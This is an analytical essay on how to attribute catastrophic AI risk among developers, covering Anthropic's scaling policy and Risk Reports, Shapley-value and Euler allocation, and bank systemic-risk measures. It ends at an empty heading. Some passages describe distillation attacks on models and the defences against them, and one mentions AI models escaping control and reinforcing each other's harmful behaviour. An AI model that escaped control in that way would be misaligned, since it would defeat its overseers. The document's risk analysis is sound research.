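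Normally Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the risk assessment. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must approve it too. The strength of this check depends on who controls the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a reading of the company's stock-market filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

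An appendix describes what Anthropic will do in three situations that depend on its competitors. The two stronger commitments apply to highly capable models, meaning those that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate progress in it. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay as long as that takes. If any competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay development or deployment.

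Neither promise of delay applies in a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation where race models predict the most danger. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but this is a statement of intent. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

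### A company's estimate of its own effect on the race

The policy also requires a Risk Report every three to six months. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic set out to assess both the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers and the "absolute" risk across the industry. It defined absolute risk as the risk if all developers had models and practices similar to its own. This definition is unusual, because real developers differ, and it can mislead. In the joint-failure case, an industry made up only of companies like Developer C would be harmless, but C adds four points to the risk in an industry that also contains A and B.

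The ratings are given in words, and in February they ranged from "very low" for automated research to "low", with substantial uncertainty, for novel chemical and biological weapons. Using words may be an honest way to reflect how little anyone knows, but nobody can subtract "very low" from "low" to calculate a developer's contribution. The ratings can also be challenged. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the section did not adequately support its verdict. Weak support for a low rating is not evidence that the risk is high. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that METR has questioned the method of a Risk Report while affirming that the risk is low.

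The passage most relevant to attribution briefly describes how Anthropic may speed up other developers. They can train on the output of its models, a practice called distillation. They can also learn its ideas from leaks or by studying its models. Its commercial success draws investment into AI, and its orders for computing capacity encourage suppliers to build more. Rivals might therefore build similar models sooner and without similar safeguards, even if Anthropic's own models were perfectly safe.

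Such indirect effects could easily exceed the direct ones. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer's own models create 0.2 percentage points of risk over a decade, and its presence also causes its rivals to start creating one point of risk a year six months earlier than they otherwise would. Its indirect contribution is then half a point, two and a half times the direct one. The February report gives no such figures. Anthropic calls the effects "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze" and treats them as a meaningful caveat to its finding that risks are low. It is also unsure whether they increase or reduce risk. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and regulation, but it might also preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states, or bring about advanced AI before there is enough computing hardware to make its growth more abrupt. Anthropic concluded, without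 settling this question, that its continued development passes a societal cost-benefit test.

The August 2026 report went into more detail. Mowshowitz lists the channels it covers: distillation, rivals' use of Claude in their own AI development (against its terms of service), the spread of internal research, and the investment that follows when a developer shows what is possible and profitable. He adds one of his own, that companies push harder when they fall behind, and thinks this has had a large effect on OpenAI.

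Something close to a measurement exists only for distillation. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary that concentrates on computer security, explains how it worked. Anthropic counted a distillation attack as successful if the attacker obtained roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and those transcripts produced a real improvement on tests of coding, cyber-offence or biology. Its defences replace the model's visible reasoning with summaries and use a smaller model to paraphrase much of the text that an agent writes between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained base models on production transcripts and measured how much the models learned. The defences clearly reduced the gains in coding and cyber-offence, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

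This is a proper experiment, but it measures only how much a student model learns from a given set of transcripts. Estimating the contribution to catastrophic risk would also require knowing how many transcripts rivals obtain, how much time these save them, and what they do with the capabilities. Anthropic reports in its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) that it disrupted distillation operations between December 2025 and August 2026, so such attempts do occur. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it argues that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That is plausible, since a copier wants capabilities and has little reason to reproduce refusals, but the argument rests on incentives rather than a count of unsafe copies.

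Mowshowitz's long account of the August report mentions no comparable experiment for the other channels. The report does give some probabilities, such as a 2% chance per decade of catastrophe from novel biological weapons, which Anthropic treats as at the high end of estimates, but that figure covers the total danger rather than Claude's part in it. Anthropic again judged that its work passes the cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits it lists, including its safety research and support for regulation, but points out that the company cannot be objective about this.

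### What a company would have to verify

A developer that wants to lower its safeguards because a rival has done so must assess the rival as well as itself, which is harder than writing a Risk Report. Williams and colleagues divide the task into three steps and find serious problems with each.

A developer that argues a rival's model already creates the same risk must first establish that the rival's model has the dangerous capability. Companies struggle to do this even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model needed them. For a rival's model, a developer may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. Overestimating the rival's capability would give the developer a false excuse to relax its own safeguards.

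Next, the company must show that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and the dangerous mistake is to underestimate them. Some safeguards are secret, and others can't be detected from the model's answers. Two companies may also use different techniques that work equally well. Williams and colleagues point out that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for judging even their own safeguards.

Finally, the developer must show that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk roughly unchanged. OpenAI referred to a "meaningful" increase in risk and Anthropic to a "small" one, but neither gave a number. If each of the three judgements were independently right 80% of the time, all three would be right only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). The errors are also unlikely to cancel out, because competition gives a company a reason to overrate its own precautions and underrate its rival's.

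Whether total risk stays the same depends on the kind of harm. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which it would: bad actors know that the rival's riskier model exists, they can easily switch to it, and they gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models with different strengths can be more harmful in combination. A criminal may use the best-known product, in which case its safeguards matter even if a lesser-known rival has none.

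The argument also fails for accidents, because harm grows with the number of people exposed. Bad medical advice from one chatbot, for example, adds to the harm from another's. Suppose a careless company has 10% of all users and a careful one has 80%. If the careful company adopts its rival's standards, the share of users with a poorly protected model rises from 10% to 90%.

The argument that a rival has already created the risk is weaker still for loss of control over AI systems. If one poorly protected model has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of two independent models escapes is almost 2%, and escaped models might also reinforce each other's harmful behaviour. So the argument holds best when a well-informed attacker can easily get the rival's model and needs only one. That can happen, but the clauses in the safety frameworks apply much more broadly.

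Companies could weaken safety standards together even if they made every assessment correctly. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In a "race to the bottom", one defector lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible company sets the standard for all. In a "boiling frog" dynamic, each company makes small changes that look acceptable on their own, so there is no single defector. If ten companies each raise the total risk by 1% of its current level every month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples within a year, yet each of the 120 decisions would pass a test that allows increases of 1%. A fixed baseline or a ceiling on the total would catch the increase, but no single company can enforce a ceiling on the others.

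Williams and colleagues also warn that relaxing a safeguard could increase a company's legal liability, because the company would already have acknowledged the danger. Some courts do not accept the defence that a harm would have happened anyway, as in cases of workers exposed to asbestos at several mines.

### When three developers create an 89% risk

Another objection to using marginal risk requires no knowledge of rivals' safeguards. The world has between three and ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts. If they are roughly alike, each accounts for about an equal share of the total risk, so switching from absolute to marginal risk reduces the figure only three- to tenfold. If the total chance of human extinction were 10%, each developer would still contribute an appalling 1 to 3.3 percentage points.

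The 1/N rule is accurate if the risks are small and independent. Three developers that each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe create a total risk of 2.97%. Without one of them the risk is 1.99%, so each has a last-in contribution of 0.98 percentage points, about a third of the total.

The rule breaks down when the risks are large. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, and any such system has a 10% chance of being safe. The first one built decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous successors. With n developers, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2ⁿ, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 times that:

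| Developers | Chance that somebody builds it | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| Two | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Three | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total. Since the three developers are identical, each can truthfully say that it adds only this much to the risk its rivals already create. Their last-in contributions sum to 8.64 points, so the method leaves more than 80 points of risk unattributed.

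This calculation assumes that the developers succeed or fail independently, that the chance of a safe system is the same whoever wins, and that a newcomer doesn't change how the others behave. Real developers share methods, so one company's success makes the others' more likely. If they always succeeded or failed together, the risk would be 72% for any number of developers and the last-in contribution would be zero. Competition can instead raise a newcomer's contribution. If the third developer's arrival made everyone hurry and cut the chance of a safe system from 10% to 5%, the risk would rise to 94.24%, and the newcomer would have added 7.84 points instead of 2.88. A small marginal contribution is therefore partly due to the calculation leaving out the effects of competition.

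### Would it help if one developer held back?

The companies' best reply is that a careful developer may reduce the total risk by staying in the race. If it left, they argue, others would continue, and the world would lose the developer's safety research and influence on policy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing", but the company argues that it can't bring one about alone.

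In the example with the 80% chances, two developers each have a 10% chance of making a powerful system safe, and the risk is 86.4%. Suppose a third developer joins that is as likely as the others to succeed and to finish first, but has a 30% chance of making its system safe. The average chance of safety rises to one in six and the risk falls to 82.7%, so the newcomer's marginal risk is negative. To reduce the risk, the newcomer needs a chance of safety above 18.7%, almost double that of its rivals, because its entry also makes it more likely that somebody builds the system.

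The result is sensitive to how the rivals react. If the careful developer's presence makes them rush, and their chance of safety drops from 10% to 5%, the risk is 86.0% and almost all of the benefit is lost. If they adopt some of its safety techniques and their chance of safety rises to 15%, the risk falls to 79.4%. Supporting the reply therefore requires evidence about how the developer influences its rivals, which the Risk Reports do not measure.

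How the harm comes about also matters. In the any-one-suffices case, a developer's withdrawal does not reduce the risk, so even a modest benefit from its presence justifies staying. In the joint-failure case, A's withdrawal would cut the risk from 10% to 3%. To cancel that reduction, A's absence would have to make B and C more than three times as dangerous as they are now.

A developer can also hold back on its own, and accept some disadvantage, without withdrawing. Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos 5 model until it had stronger safeguards, and it remained at the frontier. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites a delay to Mythos and aggressive filtering of biology questions as evidence of the company's seriousness. Such steps are limited, though. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it decided to withhold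 its strongest internal model.

Every developer can also use the same reply, and each may sincerely believe that it is the careful one. Developers have a commercial interest in giving this reply, too. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its stock-market filing, Anthropic says that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors, and that it would support pacing frontier development only if the whole industry did so. This commercial interest doesn't make the reply wrong, but it gives outsiders reason to ask for more than the company's word.

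A promise to slow down if specified rivals do the same would answer much of the objection to acting alone. At a 72% chance of disaster, even a developer with no competitors would have good reason to stop, so developers in that example mainly lack assurance that their rivals would stop too. Anthropic's appendix on competitors contains conditional promises of this kind, but the one about matching others applies only once all relevant competitors have strong safeguards, and it includes no offer of a joint slowdown to help them reach that point.

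The record of Anthropic's influence on its rivals is mixed. It was the first company to adopt a responsible scaling policy, and twelve other organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, which fits its claim to lead by example. But it also broadened its clause on less careful competitors in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI introduced similar clauses within seven months. The timing doesn't prove that rivals copied Anthropic in either case.

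## How can a shared risk be split into shares that add up?

Last-in contributions don't add up to the total risk because they treat every developer as the last to arrive. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in cooperative game theory, which studies how groups create and divide gains or costs. A developer's Shapley value is the risk it adds when it joins the industry, averaged over every possible order in which developers could join one at a time.

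### The two invented cases

Three developers can join in six orders. In the joint-failure case, they add these percentage points of risk:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| B, A, C | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Every row sums to 10 because each order starts with no developers and ends with all of them. The averages therefore also sum to 10.

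In the case where any one developer suffices, the first developer to join adds ten points and the others add nothing. Each developer comes first in two of the six orders, so its share is 20 ÷ 6, or 3⅓ points.

With more developers it is quicker to go through the groups than the orders. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the standard formula, which looks like this when R(S) is the group risk of a set S and n is the number of developers:

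φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ R(S with i) − R(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that excludes developer i, including the empty group, and |S| is the number of developers in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three developers, this fraction is 1/3 for the empty group, 1/6 for each single rival and 1/3 for both rivals. A's share in the joint-failure case is therefore (1/3 × 1) + (1/6 × 5) + (1/6 × 3) + (1/3 × 7) = 4.

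Of the ten points, A and B each create one alone, A and B together add four more, A and C together add two, and B and C together add two. Last-in contributions count A and B's four points twice, once for each of them. Averaging over the orders splits these four points equally, because A arrives after B in half the orders and before B in the other half. A's share is therefore 1 point alone, 2 with B and 1 with C, for a total of 4.

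The average also fixes the opposite problem, the vanishing shares, because it counts the orders in which a developer arrives first as well as those in which it arrives last. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, give the example of two careless campers whose fires merge and destroy a lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, but that doesn't mean either camper contributed nothing. By symmetry, each has a Shapley share of one half.

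In the joint-failure case, each share is the midpoint between the developer's stand-alone and last-in contributions (1 and 7 for A, 0 and 4 for C), so the groups in between can be skipped. This shortcut works only if all interactions are between pairs of developers. In the any-one-suffices case, the midpoints are 5 each and sum to 15 rather than to the total risk.

### Four axioms, and the one people reject

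Shapley's argument for the average was that no other rule satisfies a short list of conditions. In the usual modern version there are four, and each amounts to a claim about developers:

- Efficiency: the developers' shares sum to the total risk.
- Symmetry: two developers that add the same risk to every group of others have equal shares.
- Null player: a developer that adds no risk to any group has a share of zero.
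- Additivity: a developer's share of two dangers taken together is the sum of its shares of each.

Developer C is harmless alone but is not a null player, because it adds risk as soon as A or B is active.

The Shapley value's symmetry condition ignores fault, so a reckless company and a careful one get the same share if they add the same risk to every combination of the other companies. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that a weighted version of the value can account for responsibility as well as causation, but someone then has to choose the weights.

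Additivity looks like the weakest of the four. It suits expected losses but not the probability that at least one catastrophe happens, since two independent 10% risks combine to 19%, not 20%. A commenter in the forum thread *What are some alternatives to Shapley values* also asks why somebody who gets a bad deal in one division shouldn't get a better one in another. However, the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. Young, in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, replaces it with a monotonicity condition, under which a player's share can't fall if its contributions to every group stay the same or rise. Basteck and Huettner (2023) derive the same formula by requiring that no group can gain by manipulating the figures for its own subgroups.

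The null-player axiom is the most disputable as a principle of fairness. In *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, de Clippel and Rozen (2020) showed impartial participants what every subgroup of three people could have earned, then asked them to divide money among the three. On average, the participants respected symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null-player axiom by giving money to people who added nothing. Their choices fitted a mixture of about 37% Shapley value and 63% equal split. In the joint-failure case, that mixture would give A and B 3.6 points each and C 2.8. The weight on the Shapley value was about 50% higher when the same problem was presented as a story about musicians sharing a fee.

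These participants were dividing earnings, and people may be less willing to assign a share of blame to someone who did no harm. The null-player axiom seems right for a finding of responsibility, but it is less obviously right for a compulsory insurance fund, because one could reasonably ask every company that profits from the industry to pay something.

### A risk figure for every group

The calculation requires a risk figure for every subset of developers. A group of n developers has 2ⁿ subsets, including the empty one, so three developers require 8 figures, ten require 1,024 and twenty require 1,048,576. The number of possible orderings of the developers grows even faster, to about 2.4 quintillion for twenty.

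The shares can be estimated with far less computation by drawing orders at random and averaging what each firm adds across that sample instead of all orders. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested such an approximation on simulated economies and financial markets whose participants were language models. Four agents acting over five time steps produced 20 actions to assess, so the exact calculation required about a million subsets, as it would for an industry of 20 firms. With a sample size of 1,000, the estimated shares typically matched the exact ones almost perfectly (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions).

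Tang and colleagues could rerun their simulation without a given action, but nobody can rerun the AI industry. Sampling reduces the number of calculations, but each one still depends on somebody's judgement. In practice, people do even fewer calculations. In *Measurement and Internalization of Systemic Risk in a Global Banking Network*, Feng and Hu (2014) faced 2¹⁸² subsets of countries and calculated only the effect of removing one country at a time, which is again a last-in contribution.

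### What happens when a developer is missing

A harder problem is to say what "B and C without A" means. In the joint-failure case it is an industry with a 3% risk, on the assumption that B and C behave as they do now. They might instead take over A's customers, or slow down because they have one competitor fewer. A newcomer might also fill the gap. The table shows what each assumption does to the shares, although the actual industry and its 10% risk are the same in every row:

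| What happens without A | A | B | C | Nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C carry on as before (risk 3%) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| B and C take over A's customers (risk 6%) | 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| B and C hurry less (risk 1.5%) | 4.5 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 0 |
| A newcomer just like A always replaces it | 0 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The second and third rows change only the group risk of B and C. Each point added to it lowers A's share by a third of a point and raises B's and C's shares by a sixth each. In the last row A is a null player, because every group without it contains its double. One point of risk is attributed to nobody, since the double would create it even if A, B and C all stayed away. If all three developers had doubles waiting, all three shares would be zero and none of the 10% would be attributed to them. So the Shapley value too fails to attribute the risk if one accepts, when filling in the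 table, the argument that somebody else would have done it.

The closest precedent with rival firms comes from competition law. Napel and Welter (2017), in *Responsibility-based allocation of cartel damages*, use the Shapley value to divide the compensation that members of a price-fixing cartel owe a customer. They treat a firm outside the group as still in the market, but refusing to join the cartel and setting its own prices to maximise its profit. In their example, firms 1 and 2 sell close substitutes, firm 3 sells something more distinct, and a customer of firm 1 sues. If the firms split the bill by units sold, firm 3 pays 47%. But firm 3's membership hardly affected the price of firm 1's product, and the Shapley value for their figures gives it a share of about 9%, with 46% for firm 1 and 45% for firm 2.

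This should worry anyone who plans to divide AI risk by market share. The example also suggests a better counterfactual for AI, in which the developer takes proper precautions instead of disappearing. Its share then covers only the risk that its carelessness adds, but someone has to define proper precautions for every developer. Napel and Welter could also use equations for costs and demand to calculate what each smaller cartel would have charged, and no such equations exist for frontier AI.

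If the developers outside a group remain active, the group's risk may also depend on whether those outsiders work together or compete. Game theorists call this a game with externalities, and they have not agreed on a single solution. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (2019) examines five extensions of the Shapley value to such games. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner make a case for one of them in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities* (2025). They show that it keeps several of the original value's fairness properties, but their result depends on a particular way of defining the game that remains when a player leaves.

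Shares can also depend on company structure. Suppose B and C merge in the any-one-suffices case and continue to run both models. There are now two developers with 5 points each. B and C together had 6⅔ before, so the merger shifts 1⅔ points from them to A without changing the risk. If A splits in two instead, and each half can still set off the disaster, there are four developers with 2½ points each, and A's owners have 5 points instead of 3⅓. Mergers make no difference in the joint-failure case, again because the interaction happens only in pairs. A regulator would need a rule about which subsidiaries and partners count as one developer, and companies would have a reason to reorganise to lower their shares under it.

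Shares can also be negative. Suppose an industry consists of A, B and a new developer D, whose harmless model catches many of the errors that A's and B's agents cause together. A and B still create a 1% risk each on their own and 6% together, but D reduces the 6% to 3%. D lowers the risk by three points when it joins last and has no effect otherwise, so its share is −1 point. A and B have 2 points each. If the shares became payments, A and B would pay for more than the total risk and D would receive the difference. That is a sensible reward for a real safety benefit, but every developer would want a negative share.

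A negative share can also be an artefact of the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divided the change in expected losses from AI-assisted cyberattacks among factors such as the number of attackers and their chance of success. Several factors had negative shares, partly because the language models used in place of human experts gave narrower and less skewed ranges than the baseline data, which lowered the averages.

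### Small changes instead of removal

Financial institutions often divide the risk of a portfolio by a different method, Euler allocation, which does not require anyone to imagine a world without one of the parts. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, sets out the theory. Let uᵢ be the scale of developer i's activity, with 1 as today's level. The developer's Euler contribution is the rate at which total risk changes as its scale changes slightly:

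Eᵢ = ∂R/∂uᵢ, measured at u = (1, …, 1)

The contributions sum to the total at every scale if and only if R is homogeneous of degree 1, meaning that multiplying everyone's scale by some number multiplies the risk by the same number. A portfolio of loans fits this well, since doubling every loan doubles the possible loss.

Euler contributions generally don't add up to the total risk when harm comes from interactions between developers' systems. If harm is proportional to the number of possible meetings between A's agents and B's, doubling both populations quadruples the harm, and the contributions sum to twice the total. Probability also can't keep rising in proportion to scale, because doubling the scale of an industry with a 60% chance of catastrophe can't produce a 120% chance.

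One can try the method on the invented cases by treating each developer's scale as its independent chance of being active. In the joint-failure case the risk in percentage points is then

R = u_A + u_B + 4u_Au_B + 2u_Au_C + 2u_Bu_C

and the Euler contributions are 7, 7 and 4, exactly the last-in contributions. In the any-one-suffices case they are all zero. Euler allocation therefore brings back both faults that the Shapley value repairs. The two methods are closely related, though. If all three developers grow together from nothing to full scale, and one averages each developer's rate of change along the way, the results are 4, 4 and 2 in one case and 3⅓ each in the other.

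Finance has methods for making shares add up to the total, but they don't transfer easily. *Capital allocation and tail central moments for the multivariate normal mean-variance mixture* (2026) handles a risk measure that isn't homogeneous of degree 1 by taking a root of it, as one takes the square root of a variance to get a standard deviation. This works only if the whole risk grows with the same power of scale, and in the joint-failure case part of it grows in proportion to scale and part with the square. Tasche also describes a cruder fix, scaling the last-in contributions up or down until they sum to the total. This gives 3.9, 3.9 and 2.2 in the joint-failure case, very close to the Shapley shares, but in the any-one-suffices case it requires dividing zero by zero.

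Euler contributions can still be useful when they don't sum to the total, because they measure how much a small cut in each developer's activity would reduce the risk. A regulator can use them to decide whose activity to restrict slightly. It is also easier to picture one company running 1% fewer agents than the industry without that company. But the contributions depend on whether scale is measured in agents, users or computing power, and a developer can become much more dangerous by training a better model while all three stay the same.

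### Applications to AI so far

Nobody seems to have published Shapley shares of catastrophic risk for actual AI developers. In related work, Tang and colleagues traced simulated crashes, bursts of inflation and episodes of social polarisation to the actions of individual agents, and found that a small subset of agents typically drove them. Their counterfactual was a safe action chosen by experts, so the shares depend on the experts' idea of safe behaviour. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a numerical scheme for dividing responsibility, but only among the parties in one deployment chain. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) is closer, because it derives liability weights from the Shapley value for networks in which one party's failure can spread to others, though the parties are not AI developers.

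A rough split among five developers would need only 31 estimates, one for each non-empty group of developers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes a single ransomware scenario that required 50 estimates from each expert. Those experts could start from historical attack rates, but a panel on AI developers would have to guess how two or three companies would behave if the others had never existed.

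## How do bank regulators measure one bank's contribution to a financial crisis?

Before 2008, bank supervisors focused on whether each bank could survive its own losses. The financial crisis convinced governments that this was not enough, because one firm's failure can bring down others. *The systemic importance of financial institutions* (Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2009) compares two decisions. In 1995 the Bank of England let the merchant bank Barings fail because it correctly expected no material effect on other banks. In September 2008 the US authorities gave emergency support to AIG, a large insurer, because they feared its failure would damage the wider economy. Both firms were in serious trouble, so a measure of each firm's own health would not have distinguished them.

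Bank regulators set capital requirements for each firm, even when they want to protect the whole system, so they needed a way to divide the system's risk among its members. A regulator of frontier AI developers would need one too. But bank regulators had big advantages, because banks publish accounts, most large ones have a share price, and their losses are all financial.

### The bank's effect on the system, or the system's effect on the bank

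A bank's value at risk (VaR) is the loss that it exceeds only with a given small probability. If its weekly VaR at the 99% level is 15%, it loses more than 15% of its market value in only one week in a hundred. VaR describes the bank in isolation. Adrian and Brunnermeier (2016), in *CoVaR*, extended the idea to the whole financial system. A bank's CoVaR is the system's VaR given that the bank is in a particular state, and their main measure is the difference between distress and an ordinary week:

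ΔCoVaRᵢ = VaR(system | bank i at its own VaR) − VaR(system | bank i at its median)

Suppose the system's VaR is 5% when a bank has a median week and 11% when the bank loses 15%. The bank's ΔCoVaR is then 6 percentage points.

Adrian and Brunnermeier estimate ΔCoVaR using quantile regression, which fits a line to bad outcomes instead of average ones. The slope of that line, βᵢ, gives ΔCoVaRᵢ = βᵢ × (VaRᵢ − medianᵢ). Their data are weekly share returns for 1,823 US financial institutions between 1971 and 2013. Institutions that were larger, had more debt or relied more on short-term funding tended to have a higher ΔCoVaR later. A forward-looking version, using data to the end of 2006, would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR that materialised in the 2007–09 crisis.

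A high ΔCoVaR doesn't prove that a bank causes the system's losses. If returns follow a normal distribution, ΔCoVaR at the 99% level equals 2.33 × ρ × σ, where ρ is the correlation between the bank and the system and σ is the system's volatility. A small bank that follows the market therefore has the same ΔCoVaR as a large bank that drives it, if both are equally correlated with the system. Adrian and Brunnermeier multiply ΔCoVaR by the bank's market value to account for its size, but this doesn't separate cause from correlation. They say that the measure is not causal and should not be used to set taxes on systemic risk.

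Acharya, Pedersen, Philippon and Richardson (2010) reversed the direction. Their marginal expected shortfall (MES) is a bank's average loss when the whole system does badly, for example on the worst 5% of trading days:

MESᵢ = E[loss of bank i | system in its worst 5%]

SRISK, a related measure that Brownlees and Engle developed, is the capital a bank would lack after a severe fall in the market. Let D be the bank's debt, W the market value of its equity, L the fraction of that equity it would lose in the crisis, and k the fraction of its total funding that should be equity. The shortfall is

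SRISKᵢ = kDᵢ − (1 − k)(1 − Lᵢ)Wᵢ

A bank with €90 billion of debt and €10 billion of equity that expects to lose 60% of its equity would have €4 billion left. If k is 8%, it would need €7.52 billion of equity, so its SRISK is €3.52 billion.

| Measure | Assumed event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ΔCoVaR | The bank is in distress | The system's additional loss |
| MES | The system is in distress | The bank's expected loss |
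| SRISK | The system is in distress | The bank's missing capital |

The two directions can give opposite results for the same firm. Adrian and Brunnermeier use the example of a venture capital firm whose returns vary a lot for reasons specific to the firm. A financial crisis would probably hurt it badly, so its MES is high. But its own bad weeks are only weakly related to losses in the rest of the system, so its ΔCoVaR is low. A regulator who used MES to measure danger to others would target this firm for being vulnerable to a crisis. SRISK is still useful for estimating what a crisis would cost, because a bank that lacks capital when everyone else does too may have to stop lending or ask for a rescue.

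### Shapley shares for banks

Banks' ΔCoVaRs don't add up to the system's total risk, so Tarashev and colleagues used Shapley values, which do. They measured the risk of a group of banks by its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 0.2% of outcomes.

The calculation needs a risk figure for every group, which is the main obstacle to applying it to AI. For banks, a simple model can generate these figures. In the model, a bank defaults if the value of its assets falls below a threshold, and its creditors then lose 55% of what it owes them. Asset values depend partly on a shock that hits all banks and partly on a shock specific to each bank. The model needs only three inputs per bank: size, probability of default and exposure to the common shock. For 20 banks, 60 numbers are enough to simulate the risk of more than a million groups.

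This works because the model assumes that a bank's losses have the same probabilities whichever other banks are present. Other banks don't take over a missing bank's customers or react to its absence, so the calculation doesn't require predicting how they would behave. That assumption may be acceptable for a portfolio of loans, but it would leave out most of what makes AI developers' risks interact.

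Tarashev and colleagues applied the method to 20 large international institutions, using data for the end of 2007. The largest institution had the largest share of the risk, but the fourth-largest share belonged to an institution that was among the smallest and the least exposed to the common shock. Its share was high because it was comparatively likely to default. No single factor, whether size, default probability or common exposure, was a satisfactory substitute for the full calculation.

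*Risk Attribution Using the Shapley Value* (Tarashev, Tsatsaronis and Borio, 2016) proves that, other things being equal, a bank's systemic importance rises more than proportionally with its size. This is because a large bank's default is more likely to push total losses into the extreme range. In a hypothetical system of ten banks that differ only in size, the largest was about five times as big as the smallest but had nearly ten times its share of the risk.

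In *Using Shapley's asymmetric power index to measure banks' contributions to systemic risk*, Garratt, Webber and Willison count a bank as contributing if its losses push the system's total losses above a critical threshold. This resembles the accumulation of tolerable changes in society.

### Participating in a crisis and contributing to one

A bank that loses a lot in a crisis may not have done much to cause it. Tarashev, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2010), in *Attributing systemic risk to individual institutions*, show this with a system of five small banks, each 7% of its total size, and five large banks, each 13%. They define a systemic event by the value at risk (VaR) of the whole system, and divide that loss among the banks in two ways. A bank's participation is its expected loss in the event, while its contribution is its Shapley share, which also counts the risk it adds to every smaller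 group of banks.

| Correlation between defaults | Method | Five small banks | Five large banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Participation | 0% | 100% |
| Lower | Contribution | 34% | 66% |
| Higher | Participation | 100% | 0% |
| Higher | Contribution | 28% | 72% |

With the lower correlation, the systemic event is the default of two large banks, which costs 14.3 cents per dollar of the system's size (2 × 13 × 0.55). With the higher correlation, it is the default of four small banks, which costs 15.4 cents. Participation assigns the whole loss to the banks that default in that event, so a modest increase in correlation moves all the responsibility from the large banks to the small ones. The contribution shares change much less.

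This example is deliberately extreme because it considers only one exact level of loss. Another example averages over a range of severe losses. In it, one bank's contribution is 20% and its participation is 26%, while another bank's contribution is 27% and its participation is 25%. The two measures still rank the banks in opposite order, but the shares are much closer than in the first example.

*Measuring the systemic importance of interconnected banks* (Drehmann and Tarashev, 2011) adds lending between banks to the model. If one bank lends to another, the participation method assigns the risk of the loan to the lender, which bears the loss. The contribution method divides it equally between lender and borrower. The paper also models a clearing house, which stands between other banks and does no business outside the banking system. It imposes no direct losses on the outside world, so its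 participation is zero. But it links banks that would otherwise be separate, and its contribution is 0.22% of the system's size, out of a total risk of 4.85%.

The clearing house is much like Developer C in the joint-failure case, whose model is harmless alone but passes errors between other companies' agents. Investigators who looked only for the direct source of the damage would miss both. Participation is the right basis for pricing insurance against a crisis, because an insurer needs to know whose losses it would pay, but a regulator who wants to make the crisis less likely needs to measure contribution.

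MES is a participation measure, so the choice between it and a Shapley share depends partly on which question the regulator wants to answer. Their results can differ without either being wrong.

### How much the estimates vary

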